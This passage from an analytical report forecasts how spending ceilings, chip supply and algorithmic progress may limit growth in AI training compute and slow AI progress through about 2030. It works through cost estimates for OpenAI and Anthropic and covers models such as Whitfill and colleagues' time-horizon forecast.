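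The forecast was about what developers could do, and they may choose not to do it. In mid-2026, the largest known training run was still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 400 times larger. If Grok 4 still holds the record at the end of 2026, the largest run would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to reach that size by the end of 2030.

### Which limit comes first

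Uncertain returns already seem to limit the size of final training runs. Most of Anthropic's models released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) passes on a clarification that this includes reinforcement learning, though a reader points out that the largest Claude models may be exceptions. At 30 percent utilization, 100,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in 39 days. Those chips would amount to about 8 percent of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025, so it could have trained much larger models if it had thought this was the best use of its chips.

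The limit on how long training runs can last will probably bind next, around 2027. It cuts yearly growth by only a factor of 1.4, and it affects only labs that are still making their runs longer.

Chip supply will probably be the first limit to greatly slow the growth of a lab's total compute, most likely between 2028 and 2030. The rise in rental prices in 2026 suggests that chips are already scarce. The 2024 study put power first, but labs and their suppliers have found power faster than the study assumed. Many companies can also build power plants, while only a few can make the memory and packaging that chips need. Longer lead times could slow growth sooner if investors lost confidence and insisted on seeing results before paying for the next expansion.

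Labs might also agree to a limit. Kaplan discusses a proposal from OpenAI's Pachocki that each lab commit not to push its models' pretraining loss below a certain level until it can understand and monitor their behavior well enough. Such a commitment would weaken the reason for larger pretraining runs. But reinforcement learning doesn't affect pretraining loss, so labs could keep increasing the compute they use for it.

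Data and latency will probably be the last limits to bind. Developers can generate more data if they are willing to use compute for it, and even under the lowest estimate, latency would allow a training run 6,000 times as large as Grok 4's.

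## A worked estimate from the figures of late 2026

The results below show what follows if a growth rate holds. They are illustrations, because nothing guarantees that it will hold.

### Two labs and the hyperscalers' budgets

Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, and that spending has grown about fourfold a year. The $730 billion in capital expenditure that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026 can serve as a ceiling.

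1. The ceiling is 18.3 times present spending (730 / 40), or 1.26 factors of ten.
2. Fourfold growth is 0.60 factors of ten a year.
3. Dividing 1.26 by 0.60 gives 2.1 years.

The ceiling may also rise. If it grows 23 percent a year, as Epoch AI estimates the hyperscalers' operating cash flow has, the gap shrinks by a factor of only 3.25 a year (4 / 1.23), and Anthropic needs 2.5 years to reach the ceiling. If it grows 70 percent a year, the recent pace of capital expenditure, Anthropic needs 3.4 years. According to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026), stock analysts on average expect the four companies to spend $1.04 trillion in 2027. That is 42 percent more than this year, a growth rate between the two above.

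OpenAI's spending is about $50 billion in 2026 and has grown threefold a year. The table shows the number of years until each lab's spending equals the four companies' capital expenditure.

| | Fixed ceiling | Ceiling grows 23% a year | 42% a year | 70% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic ($40 billion, fourfold) | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| OpenAI ($50 billion, threefold) | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
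| Both labs together | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

The bottom row is the most realistic, since the two labs can't both have the whole budget.

The 70 percent column is hard to believe for either lab alone. Reaching the ceiling that late would require Anthropic to be spending $4.4 trillion a year in early 2030, or OpenAI $8.9 trillion a year in 2031. Those sums are 13 and 27 percent of today's US GDP. With 23 percent growth, each lab would reach the ceiling at $1.2 trillion to $1.4 trillion a year, or about 4 percent of GDP, which is still enormous for one company.

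These estimates are also somewhat too long, because they compare the labs' rent with the price their suppliers pay for equipment. At the prices used earlier for a tenth of a gigawatt, a year's rent is $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion, while the building and its equipment cost $3.8 billion. Each additional dollar of yearly rent therefore requires $1.60 to $3.20 of investment. If Anthropic's spending rises from $40 billion to $160 billion, its suppliers must invest $190 billion to $380 billion in the extra capacity. The next fourfold rise would require $760 billion to $1.5 trillion, which exceeds the fixed ceiling of $730 billion. Measured this way, Anthropic reaches the ceiling in 1.0 to 1.5 years instead of 2.1.

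Anthropic could delay this by renting equipment that its suppliers have already bought for other purposes, as it did with Colossus 1. With both effects included, the hyperscalers' budgets could probably support the two labs' present growth for about two years, until late 2028, but this estimate could easily be off by a year either way.

### A single training run

A frontier training run costs about $500 million. If that cost triples every year, it will reach $100 billion, 200 times as much, in 4.8 years. Epoch AI finds that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate it would take 4.2 years. At the average rate since GPT-3, which is 2.3-fold a year, it would take 6.4 years.

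The $100 billion is a round number, but the amount of hardware it implies gives some idea of whether anyone could pay it. At the same rental prices, a three-month run costing $100 billion would occupy $630 billion to $1.3 trillion worth of data centers. A nine-month run at the same cost would occupy $210 billion to $420 billion worth.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects investment in the hardware used for the largest training run in 2030. In the median scenario, this investment grows about threefold a year and reaches $200 billion. It reaches only $30 billion if AI disappoints and developers stop at the clusters they were already building, and $1 trillion if investors become convinced that AI will soon automate much of the economy. Epoch AI lowered its median and high figures after finding that the first versions would have required an unreasonable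 amount of electric power. On these figures, a $100 billion run would need at least the median scenario, even if it lasted nine months.

Epoch AI made its median projection in May 2025, before OpenAI cut its pretraining compute for GPT-5, and assumed that AI revenue would keep growing about as fast as investment. In the same scenario, about 30 notable models would have used more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. Kaplan said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below that level, which suggests that at least one leading developer is below the projected trend.

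### If research budgets really were constant

Alphabet's research expense of $61.1 billion is the largest among the big technology companies, apart from Amazon's technology and infrastructure item, which is broader. To put numbers on the old premise of a constant research budget, suppose Alphabet never raised this expense and the cost of its largest training run tripled every year from $500 million.

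| Years from now | Cost of the run | Share of a $61.1 billion budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.5 billion | 0.8% |
| 1 | $1.5 billion | 2.5% |
| 2 | $4.5 billion | 7% |
| 3 | $13.5 billion | 22% |
| 4 | $40.5 billion | 66% |

The training run would use the whole budget after 4.4 years, or after 4.9 years if the limit were Amazon's $108.5 billion. Other research would lose little funding in the first two years but a great deal in the third and fourth.

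Spending reaches the limit much sooner if all research compute is counted instead of a single training run. A company that spends $25 billion a year on research compute, roughly OpenAI's present level, and triples that spending every year would reach a fixed research budget of $61.1 billion a year in about ten months. Under the same budget, a single run could keep growing for years. Large companies do raise their research budgets, so this calculation tests the premise of a fixed budget and is not a forecast for Alphabet.

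### How much each assumption matters

If spending grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months, so doubling the ceiling adds half a year of growth. The next table starts from Anthropic's $40 billion and keeps each ceiling fixed.

| Yearly spending growth | Years to $365 billion | Years to $730 billion | Years to $1.46 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 3-fold | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
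| 2-fold | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 1.65-fold | 4.4 | 5.8 | 7.2 |

Slowing from fourfold to twofold growth adds more than two years, as much as a ceiling 18 times higher would.

Errors in the other inputs that sound large make little difference:

- Wall Street's consensus for AI capital expenditure in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, as The Next Web (2026) reports. Using the January figure would shorten the estimate for Anthropic by less than four months.
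- Without the extra it paid for short-term compute, Anthropic might be spending only about $30 billion a year. Starting from that figure makes the estimate two to three months longer.
- Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. If the whole ceiling grew at that rate instead of 23 percent, Anthropic would have six more weeks.

The share of the ceiling that a lab can get matters more. If the hyperscalers devoted at most a quarter of their capital expenditure to any one lab, Anthropic's growth would end a year sooner.

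### Growth after the ceiling

Once a lab reaches its spending ceiling, its spending grows only as fast as the ceiling does, but its compute grows faster than that because hardware keeps getting cheaper.

If the spending ceiling grows 23 percent a year and price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, training compute grows about 1.7-fold a year (1.23 × 1.4). Epoch AI puts the historical gain in price-performance at about 30 percent a year, though the gain has been about 49 percent a year since 2023.

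| Growth in the ceiling | Price-performance improves 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.49-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 23% | 1.6-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 42% | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 70% | 2.2-fold | 2.4-fold | 2.5-fold |

The world's AI computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold in the past year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is close to the bottom row, as expected while capital expenditure is still growing about 70 percent a year.

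The slowdown would still be large. If spending triples each year and price-performance improves 1.4-fold, OpenAI's compute grows tenfold in 1.6 years. If compute grows only 1.7-fold a year, the same increase takes a little over four years.

If a company owns its chips, its computing growth would slow more gradually. Suppose it has raised its spending on chips 70 percent a year and then holds it constant. Its chips last six years, and each year's chips do 1.4 times as much per dollar as the last. Its computing power still grows 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, before settling at 1.4-fold, because the new chips add much more computing power than is lost when old ones wear out. Epoch AI likewise sees no reason to expect a "wall" if the leading labs' compute growth slows around 2029.

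### OpenAI's own plans

OpenAI expects to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to a July 2026 presentation described in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). If spending starts at $50 billion in 2026 and grows at a constant rate, that total implies growth of about 65 percent a year and spending of about $370 billion in 2030. Tripling spending every year instead would use up the $856 billion by early 2029. If OpenAI tripled its spending only once, to $150 billion in 2027, it could then raise spending by only about 20 percent a year through 2030 and stay within the total.

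If OpenAI's spending grew 65 percent a year, it would reach $730 billion in 5.4 years. If that ceiling rose 23 percent a year, reaching it would take about nine years, and if it rose 70 percent a year, OpenAI would never reach it. So if OpenAI follows its plan, its growth will slow long before its spending reaches the hyperscalers' budgets.

But the plan has changed quickly. In February, OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reports that the projection had risen to $750 billion by July. If all three totals cover the same five years, the implied growth rate rose from 45 to 57 and then 65 percent. Part of the increase may be due to differing definitions, since the February target was for compute alone and the $856 billion includes infrastructure.

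The projection also depends on revenue growing from about $36 billion this year to $350 billion in 2030, or 77 percent a year. Smooth growth at that rate would bring in about $760 billion over the five years. OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in, which makes about $1.04 trillion available for compute, staff and everything else. The sums are therefore roughly consistent, but only if revenue rises almost tenfold. (Partners also finance much of the construction, so OpenAI's own cash flow shows only part of the cost.)

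OpenAI prepared the presentation for a computing deal, so it had reason to show both high demand for compute and enough future revenue to pay for it. The Financial Times first reported the cash figure, which Reuters could not immediately verify (Dey, 2026, *OpenAI expects to burn through almost $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*).

### Analysts' forecasts for 2027

Forecasts of capital expenditure in 2027 range from $1.04 trillion to more than $1.5 trillion, but they count different companies. The lowest figure is a consensus reported by the investment bank Jefferies, and it covers only four companies. Goldman Sachs expects $1.2 trillion from the five largest American hyperscalers, against a consensus of $1.1 trillion, according to الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026). Gibson's *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*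 (2026) summarizes a study by the credit rating agency S&P that includes SpaceX. The market research firm TrendForce adds four Chinese companies and gets the highest total, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

| Forecast | Companies | Capital expenditure in 2027 | Growth from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus reported by Jefferies | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | $1.04 trillion | 42% |
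| Goldman Sachs | Five American hyperscalers | $1.2 trillion | More than 50% |
| S&P | Jefferies' four, Oracle and SpaceX | More than $1.3 trillion | Not given |
| TrendForce | Jefferies' four, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | More than $1.5 trillion | 60% |

The growth rates are easier to compare than the totals, and all of them are below the 70 percent trend and well below the threefold to fourfold growth at the labs. They would also be a marked slowdown from 2026, when TrendForce expects its nine companies to spend 106 percent more than the year before. But forecasters have been raising their figures, and TrendForce earlier expected only 50 percent growth in 2027.

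The hyperscalers have given no totals for 2027. Fitzgerald quotes Amazon as expecting to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet as expecting its capital expenditure to "increase significantly".

Most of these forecasters do business with the companies they study. Investment banks can earn fees by arranging bond and share sales, and rating agencies usually collect fees from the companies whose debt they rate. This doesn't make their figures wrong, and some of their staff openly express doubts, such as Christopher Wood of Jefferies, who thinks the spending race may peak or at least pause in 2026. Jefferies also found that investors had recently begun to demand noticeably more interest for the risk of lending to companies, a sign of growing worry about AI debt.

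Apollo's chief economist noted in July that analysts had raised their five-year forecasts of the hyperscalers' cash flow, but had raised their forecasts of capital expenditure even more (Apollo (2026)). That would leave more for lenders to finance, and Apollo, which led the lending for Anthropic's chips, would benefit. Goldman estimates that the hyperscalers would need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue to break even on their spending. OpenAI and Anthropic together now spend about $90 billion a year on compute, and only part of that goes to the hyperscalers.

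Shareholders can also object before lenders do. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent the day after its third-quarter results, as Chittum reports, although slow growth in its search business worried investors too. If reactions like this made the companies more cautious, the ceiling would grow more slowly than the analysts expect.

Extrapolating investment in a lab quickly produces implausible sums. Anthropic had raised $141 billion when it filed to go public. If that total grew 3.5-fold a year, it would exceed $14 trillion by mid-2030, more than 40 percent of current US GDP. Long before then, Anthropic would have to pay for most of its growth out of revenue, or grow more slowly.

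### Common mistakes

The largest errors come from comparing the cost of renting hardware with the cost of buying it. An analyst might take Epoch AI's $200 billion of hardware as the ceiling for a training run that costs $500 million to rent, which gives 5.5 years at threefold annual growth. But that run already uses hardware worth $3 billion to $6 billion, so a proper comparison gives 3.2 to 3.8 years. Mixing research with other compute causes a smaller error. Epoch AI estimates that about 40 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to serving customers. Comparing Anthropic's total compute spending with a limit on research spending would make the estimate about four months too short at fourfold annual growth.

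It is also easy to count the same dollar twice. OpenAI's $856 billion, for example, overlaps with the analysts' totals. Adding the two labs' $90 billion to the $730 billion ceiling also double-counts, but it lengthens the estimate for Anthropic by only a month. Assigning the whole ceiling to each lab is a larger error, which makes growth seem to last five months too long for Anthropic and nine months too long for OpenAI.

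A few good months can make a growth rate look much higher than it is. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which would mean roughly 80-fold growth over a year. Epoch AI considers that almost certainly unsustainable. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI grew about 7.5-fold a year through August, according to Epoch AI (2026). At that rate, the two companies would take in more than today's US GDP within three years. Anthropic's compute spending tripled in half a year, and extending that rate would cut its time to the $730 billion ceiling from 2.1 years to 1.3. A short lull can mislead just as badly. An analyst who extended the stall of 2018 to 2021 would have missed nearly all the growth since.

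## What slower spending growth would mean for AI progress

### Garfinkel's argument

Many readers took OpenAI's 2018 measurements as a sign that very capable AI was closer than they had thought. In an essay first published that December, Garfinkel argued that the same data could just as easily mean it was further away. People already knew what AI systems could do, so if those systems had used far more compute than people assumed, each increase in compute had produced less progress than they assumed. The growth in compute would also end sooner, for the reasons Carey had given. So if compute was a main driver of progress, people should expect progress to slow fairly soon, and to be underwhelmed by how far AI had come by then.

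Someone who believed that training compute doubled every two years would have estimated that it grew sevenfold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, or 0.85 factors of ten. It actually grew 300,000-fold, or 5.5 factors of ten. The progress they saw is the same either way, so they should conclude that a tenfold increase in compute yields only about 15 percent as much progress as they had thought.

Garfinkel thought this was the default interpretation because people read similar trends in other sciences that way. Drug companies have spent exponentially more on research, with ever better tools, but have developed new drugs at only a steady pace. The industry calls this Eroom's law (Moore's law spelled backward) and worries about it. Garfinkel wanted clear reasons for treating AI differently, though he accepted there might be some.

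Faster growth in compute might matter because it would bring closer the point at which AI systems have about as much compute as a human brain, if that is what they need to do most of what people do. Making this argument requires estimating the threshold, showing that compute will reach it before the money runs out, and showing that reaching it would be nearly enough to build such a system. Garfinkel thought it very difficult to make all three steps convincing. He also noted that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects, so it implies little about progress if what matters is the compute available to a typical talented researcher.

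### Crox's reply and Carey's milestones

Crox answered with a simple equation:

capability = compute × algorithms

If compute is higher than expected, either the algorithms are worse or the systems are more capable than people believed. Garfinkel's conclusion requires ruling out the second possibility, and Crox thought nobody could measure capability precisely enough to do that. But Crox agreed that lowering one's opinion of the algorithms was probably the right default. When a reader asked what would follow if a good measure existed, Crox said Garfinkel would be right, as long as people had already known roughly where AI stood on that measure and how fast it was improving.

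Crox's other reply was that the absolute amount of compute might matter more than the rate of return. If compute passed the level of a human brain before the growth ended, a later slowdown would matter less. This argument relied on three milestones that Carey had calculated, which assume that AI learns as efficiently as a brain does. Carey used 10^18 operations per second, the median of several published estimates of the compute needed to simulate a brain. Crox preferred 10^16, arguing that reproducing a brain's useful work takes less compute than simulating its physical details.

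| Milestone | FLOP at Carey's median | FLOP at Crox's lower figure |
|---|---|---|
| A brain running for 18 years of childhood | 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^24 |
| A brain playing as many Go games as AlphaGo Zero needed to become superhuman (about 300 years) | 9 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^25 |
| The evolution of nervous systems | At least 3 × 10^41 | Not estimated |

Carey guessed that human-level AI would be easier than the evolution milestone suggests, and could arrive before or after the Go milestone. The milestones are very loose guides, because the estimates he collected of the brain's computing speed ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations per second. At the lowest estimate, AlphaGo Zero had already passed the childhood milestone.

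### How the two sides did

Garfinkel was right that the growth would soon slow, but wrong that the results would be underwhelming. GPT-3 used at most about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go, yet it could write fluently about almost any subject. General-purpose models have since solved major open problems in mathematics.

Progress in AI has also sped up, unlike progress in drug research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many tests, rose almost twice as fast over the last two years it studied as over the two years before, with growth speeding up in April 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. The growth rate of training compute did not double in that period, so a tenfold increase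 in compute came with more progress than before.

Compute reached some of the milestones, though later than Carey and Crox expected. GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for Crox's version of the childhood milestone. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which passed Crox's Go milestone and came close to Carey's median for the childhood milestone. But nothing that looks like a threshold appeared at these levels. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that leading systems could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

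Crox's doubts about measurement have held up better than the milestones. Garfinkel's inference was reasonable for someone extrapolating from results without knowing how fast compute was growing. It failed as a forecast because it depended on the return on compute staying about the same, and better algorithms raised that return.

### Effective compute

Effective compute combines both sources of progress, compute and algorithms, in one quantity. If a new method lets a developer reach the same result with a third of the operations, then a run of a given size has three times as much effective compute as before. The growth rates multiply:

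growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × yearly algorithmic gain

Suppose that training compute has grown 4.5-fold a year while algorithms have improved sixfold. Effective compute has then grown 27-fold a year, or 1.43 factors of ten. Once spending reaches its ceiling, growth in compute might fall to about 1.7-fold a year. There are two simple possibilities for what happens next:

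- **Algorithms keep improving sixfold a year.** Effective compute then grows about tenfold a year, or 1.01 factors of ten, which is 70 percent of the old pace.
- **Algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute.** The yearly algorithmic gain falls to 1.9-fold and effective compute grows only 3.2-fold, which is 35 percent of the old pace.

A thousandfold increase in effective compute took 2.1 years at the old pace. It would take 3.0 years in the first case and 5.9 in the second.

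### How fast algorithms improve

The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues. Tests of AI models quickly become too easy, and the tests that replace them are too hard for older models. Ho and colleagues placed all the tests and models on a single scale by using results from models that had taken more than one test. Epoch AI can use such a scale to compare frontier models that used different amounts of compute, and estimate how much of the improvement came from the extra compute and how much from better software.

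"Algorithmic progress" is a loose name for the second part. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes better data and training techniques as well as better algorithms. If analysts miss some of the compute used for reinforcement learning or to generate artificial training data, they will also credit its effects to algorithms.

Other estimates range from threefold to 60-fold a year. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues, which covered pretraining from 2012 to 2023, found about threefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes training after pretraining, finds that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. This range probably overstates progress at the frontier, because followers can catch up by training on a leading model's output, which doesn't help the leader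 go further.

The table repeats the example with these rates.

| Yearly algorithmic gain before the slowdown | Pace kept if algorithms don't depend on compute | Pace kept if they slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 63% | 35% |
| 6-fold | 70% | 35% |
| 16-fold | 77% | 35% |
| 60-fold | 83% | 35% |

Whether algorithms depend on compute changes the result by 28 to 48 percentage points, which is more than the 20-point change from a twentyfold disagreement about the rate.

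### Algorithms that need scale

Algorithmic progress could depend on compute in two ways. Researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. And some methods save a lot of compute only in large training runs, so they would help less if runs stopped growing.

Ho and colleagues had estimated that algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They took a small modern language model, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain. Improvements they did not test themselves might add another factor of up to ten, which would still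 leave the total gain at small scale below a hundredfold, far short of 22,000.

Most of the rest seems to come from the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. It was about sixfold at 10^15 FLOP and 28-fold at 10^17, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, so it roughly doubled with each tenfold increase in compute, without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate the advantage to about 77-fold at the compute scale of 2017.

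A second change that depended on scale was a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these two changes account for 88 percent of the gains they could explain, measured in orders of magnitude. Much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may therefore come from two old inventions whose benefits grew as compute increased. Most of those benefits would not have appeared if compute had stopped growing in 2017.

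The largest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, so the figures for full-scale models are extrapolations over many orders of magnitude. The result also depends on the baseline, because efficiency rises with compute when measured against the LSTM but not when measured against an early transformer.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Compute grows little in that time compared with ten years, so scale can inflate the measured gains only slightly. Davidson accepts that dependence on scale makes it harder for AI research to speed itself up without more compute, but thinks the effect is small.

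### The time-horizon model

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works out how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress if improving algorithms requires compute for experiments. It measures progress by the time horizon, a statistic from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems' abilities. The time horizon is the length of the software tasks that an AI system completes half of the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

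Their model has two parts. In the first, the time horizon depends only on effective compute. In the second, the speed at which algorithms improve depends on the compute used for experiments:

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here A is the algorithmic gain so far and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ describes how much faster research goes with more compute, and β describes how much harder new ideas are to find as the algorithms get better. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate for A proportional to E^λ / A^β. For that rate to hold steady, E^λ and A^β have to grow equally fast. In logarithmic terms, algorithms then improve λ/β times as fast as experimental compute grows.

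If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, the model gives

growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in research compute

where all growth is logarithmic and γ is the effect of training compute on the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these numbers, a tenfold increase in research compute eventually makes the largest run ten times bigger and algorithms 8.9 times better. Effective compute rises 89-fold and the time horizon rises 7.7-fold.

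The growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of research compute, so if research compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. This case corresponds to the 35 percent column in the table above.

### The evidence for the model

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first part of the model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Language models in a family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, so comparing them shows the effect of compute alone. If the model being tested is right, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for every family.

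The line fitted well over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within groups, and 95 percent after adjustment for models with too little or too much data for their size. But Whitfill and colleagues had only 30 data points and inferred most of the time horizons from other tests. The gains also leveled off somewhat for the largest models. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

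The test compares models that share the same algorithms, so it can't check the second part, that better algorithms require more compute to discover. The conclusion depends mostly on that part, which rests on a standard economic model of research and on the fact that compute and time horizons grew at steady rates over the same years.

Even the steady rate is now in doubt, because Epoch AI reports that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by about 40 percent in October 2024. If growth in research compute did not speed up as well, the two growth rates are not proportional. The abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure as they improve, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

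Whitfill and colleagues also use the slope and the growth in time horizons to calculate that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year. Their 95 percent confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold, so it is compatible with nearly every other estimate.

### The projected delays

To forecast progress, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections through 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate, and that growth after 2030 would stay at the pace of the last projected year. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows about as fast as before until roughly 2028, then more slowly.

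AI would reach 50 percent reliability on one-month tasks in 2029 on the old trend, but in 2033 with the slowdown. The slowdown would delay 80 percent reliability on these tasks by seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because a larger share of the progress toward them happens during the slow period. If progress falls to 35 percent of its previous pace, a milestone that was one year away takes 2.9 years, and one that was three years away takes 8.6. The delays also grow if extra compute brings diminishing returns, as the leveling off in the Llama and Qwen data suggests. With diminishing returns, AI that can do one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

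Whitfill and colleagues present this as an illustration, and the spending plan behind it is out of date. OpenAI's current plan implies spending growth of about 65 percent a year. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, OpenAI's compute would grow 2.3-fold a year. Under the model, slowing from 4.5-fold growth to this rate would reduce AI progress to 56 percent of its old pace, assuming that research keeps its share of the compute. This is a milder slowdown than in the 35 percent case.

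The long delays also assume that each doubling of task length is equally hard, so that going from one-month to two-month tasks is as difficult as going from one-hour to two-hour tasks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a common argument against this, which is that a system that can plan and correct its mistakes well enough for tasks lasting several weeks should also be able to handle tasks lasting several months. If that is right, the last doublings would take much less additional compute than the trend implies.

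### Progress without larger training runs

According to Kaplan, algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. His evidence is strong for Anthropic at least, because he can see the company's figures, and most of its 2026 models used under 10^26 FLOP.

Some of the gains came after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index and GPT-4.5 only 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. Much of these gains came from reinforcement learning, which also uses compute. The comparisons therefore show that pretraining isn't the only source of progress, but they don't show that compute doesn't matter.

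OpenAI's pretraining results showed a similar pattern until recently. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. But since early 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026).

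It isn't clear how much of that came from more compute. OpenAI's overall compute spending is rising about threefold this year, but the company could also have found better pretraining methods. Part of the change might be measurement error, since OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Algorithms can account for most of the progress and also depend on compute, because researchers discover and test them by running experiments. In 2024, OpenAI used about nine-tenths of its research compute for work other than final training runs. So the evidence that algorithms contribute most does not by itself favor the 70 percent case over the 35 percent case.

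Anthropic's case counts against one assumption in Whitfill and colleagues' model, that compute for final training runs and compute for experiments grow together. If a lab's experiments grow fourfold a year while its final runs stay the same size, the model implies that effective compute grows 3.7-fold a year, compared with 15-fold if both grow fourfold. So if Anthropic's final runs have grown little, its models should have improved at about half the usual pace in logarithmic terms, but they don't seem to have slowed that much. Either experiments contribute more than the model assumes, or something other than compute is driving algorithmic progress. However, the largest Claude models may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, which would weaken this argument.

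### When AI does the research

In their main model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that only compute limits research, so AI systems that do the work of researchers can't speed it up. They say the model would stop applying if AI research began to accelerate itself without more compute.

An appendix to the paper adds human researchers as a second input, using an estimate that labor has twice the weight of compute in finding better algorithms. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, as it has so far, halving the growth of compute cuts progress by about 45 percent instead of 50, which hardly changes the forecast.

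But the result is very different if AI systems count as researchers. With the same numbers, if growth in compute fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labor would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to make up for it completely. No company could hire people that fast. A lab might manage it for a while with AI, if better models and cheaper computing let it run many more AI researchers each year, though these AI researchers would also use chips that experiments need.

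*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI now makes engineers at a leading lab about 1.6 times as fast but speeds up overall AI progress by only 15 to 20 percent. The overall effect is smaller because engineering is only part of the labor, better algorithms also require compute for experiments, and algorithms are only one source of progress.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a later stage, which starts when AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Research speeds up as the models get better:

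speed of progress = research productivity × √(research compute)

Quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress. Research productivity depends on how capable the AI is, and rises tenfold over the period. If compute grows fourfold a year, the period lasts 18 months, with the first half of the progress taking about 15 months and the second half taking three.

Solving Gan's equations with slower growth in compute gives much smaller delays than the time-horizon model does:

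| Yearly growth in compute | Length of the period |
|---|---|
| 4-fold | 18 months |
| 1.7-fold | 24 months |
| None | 32 months |

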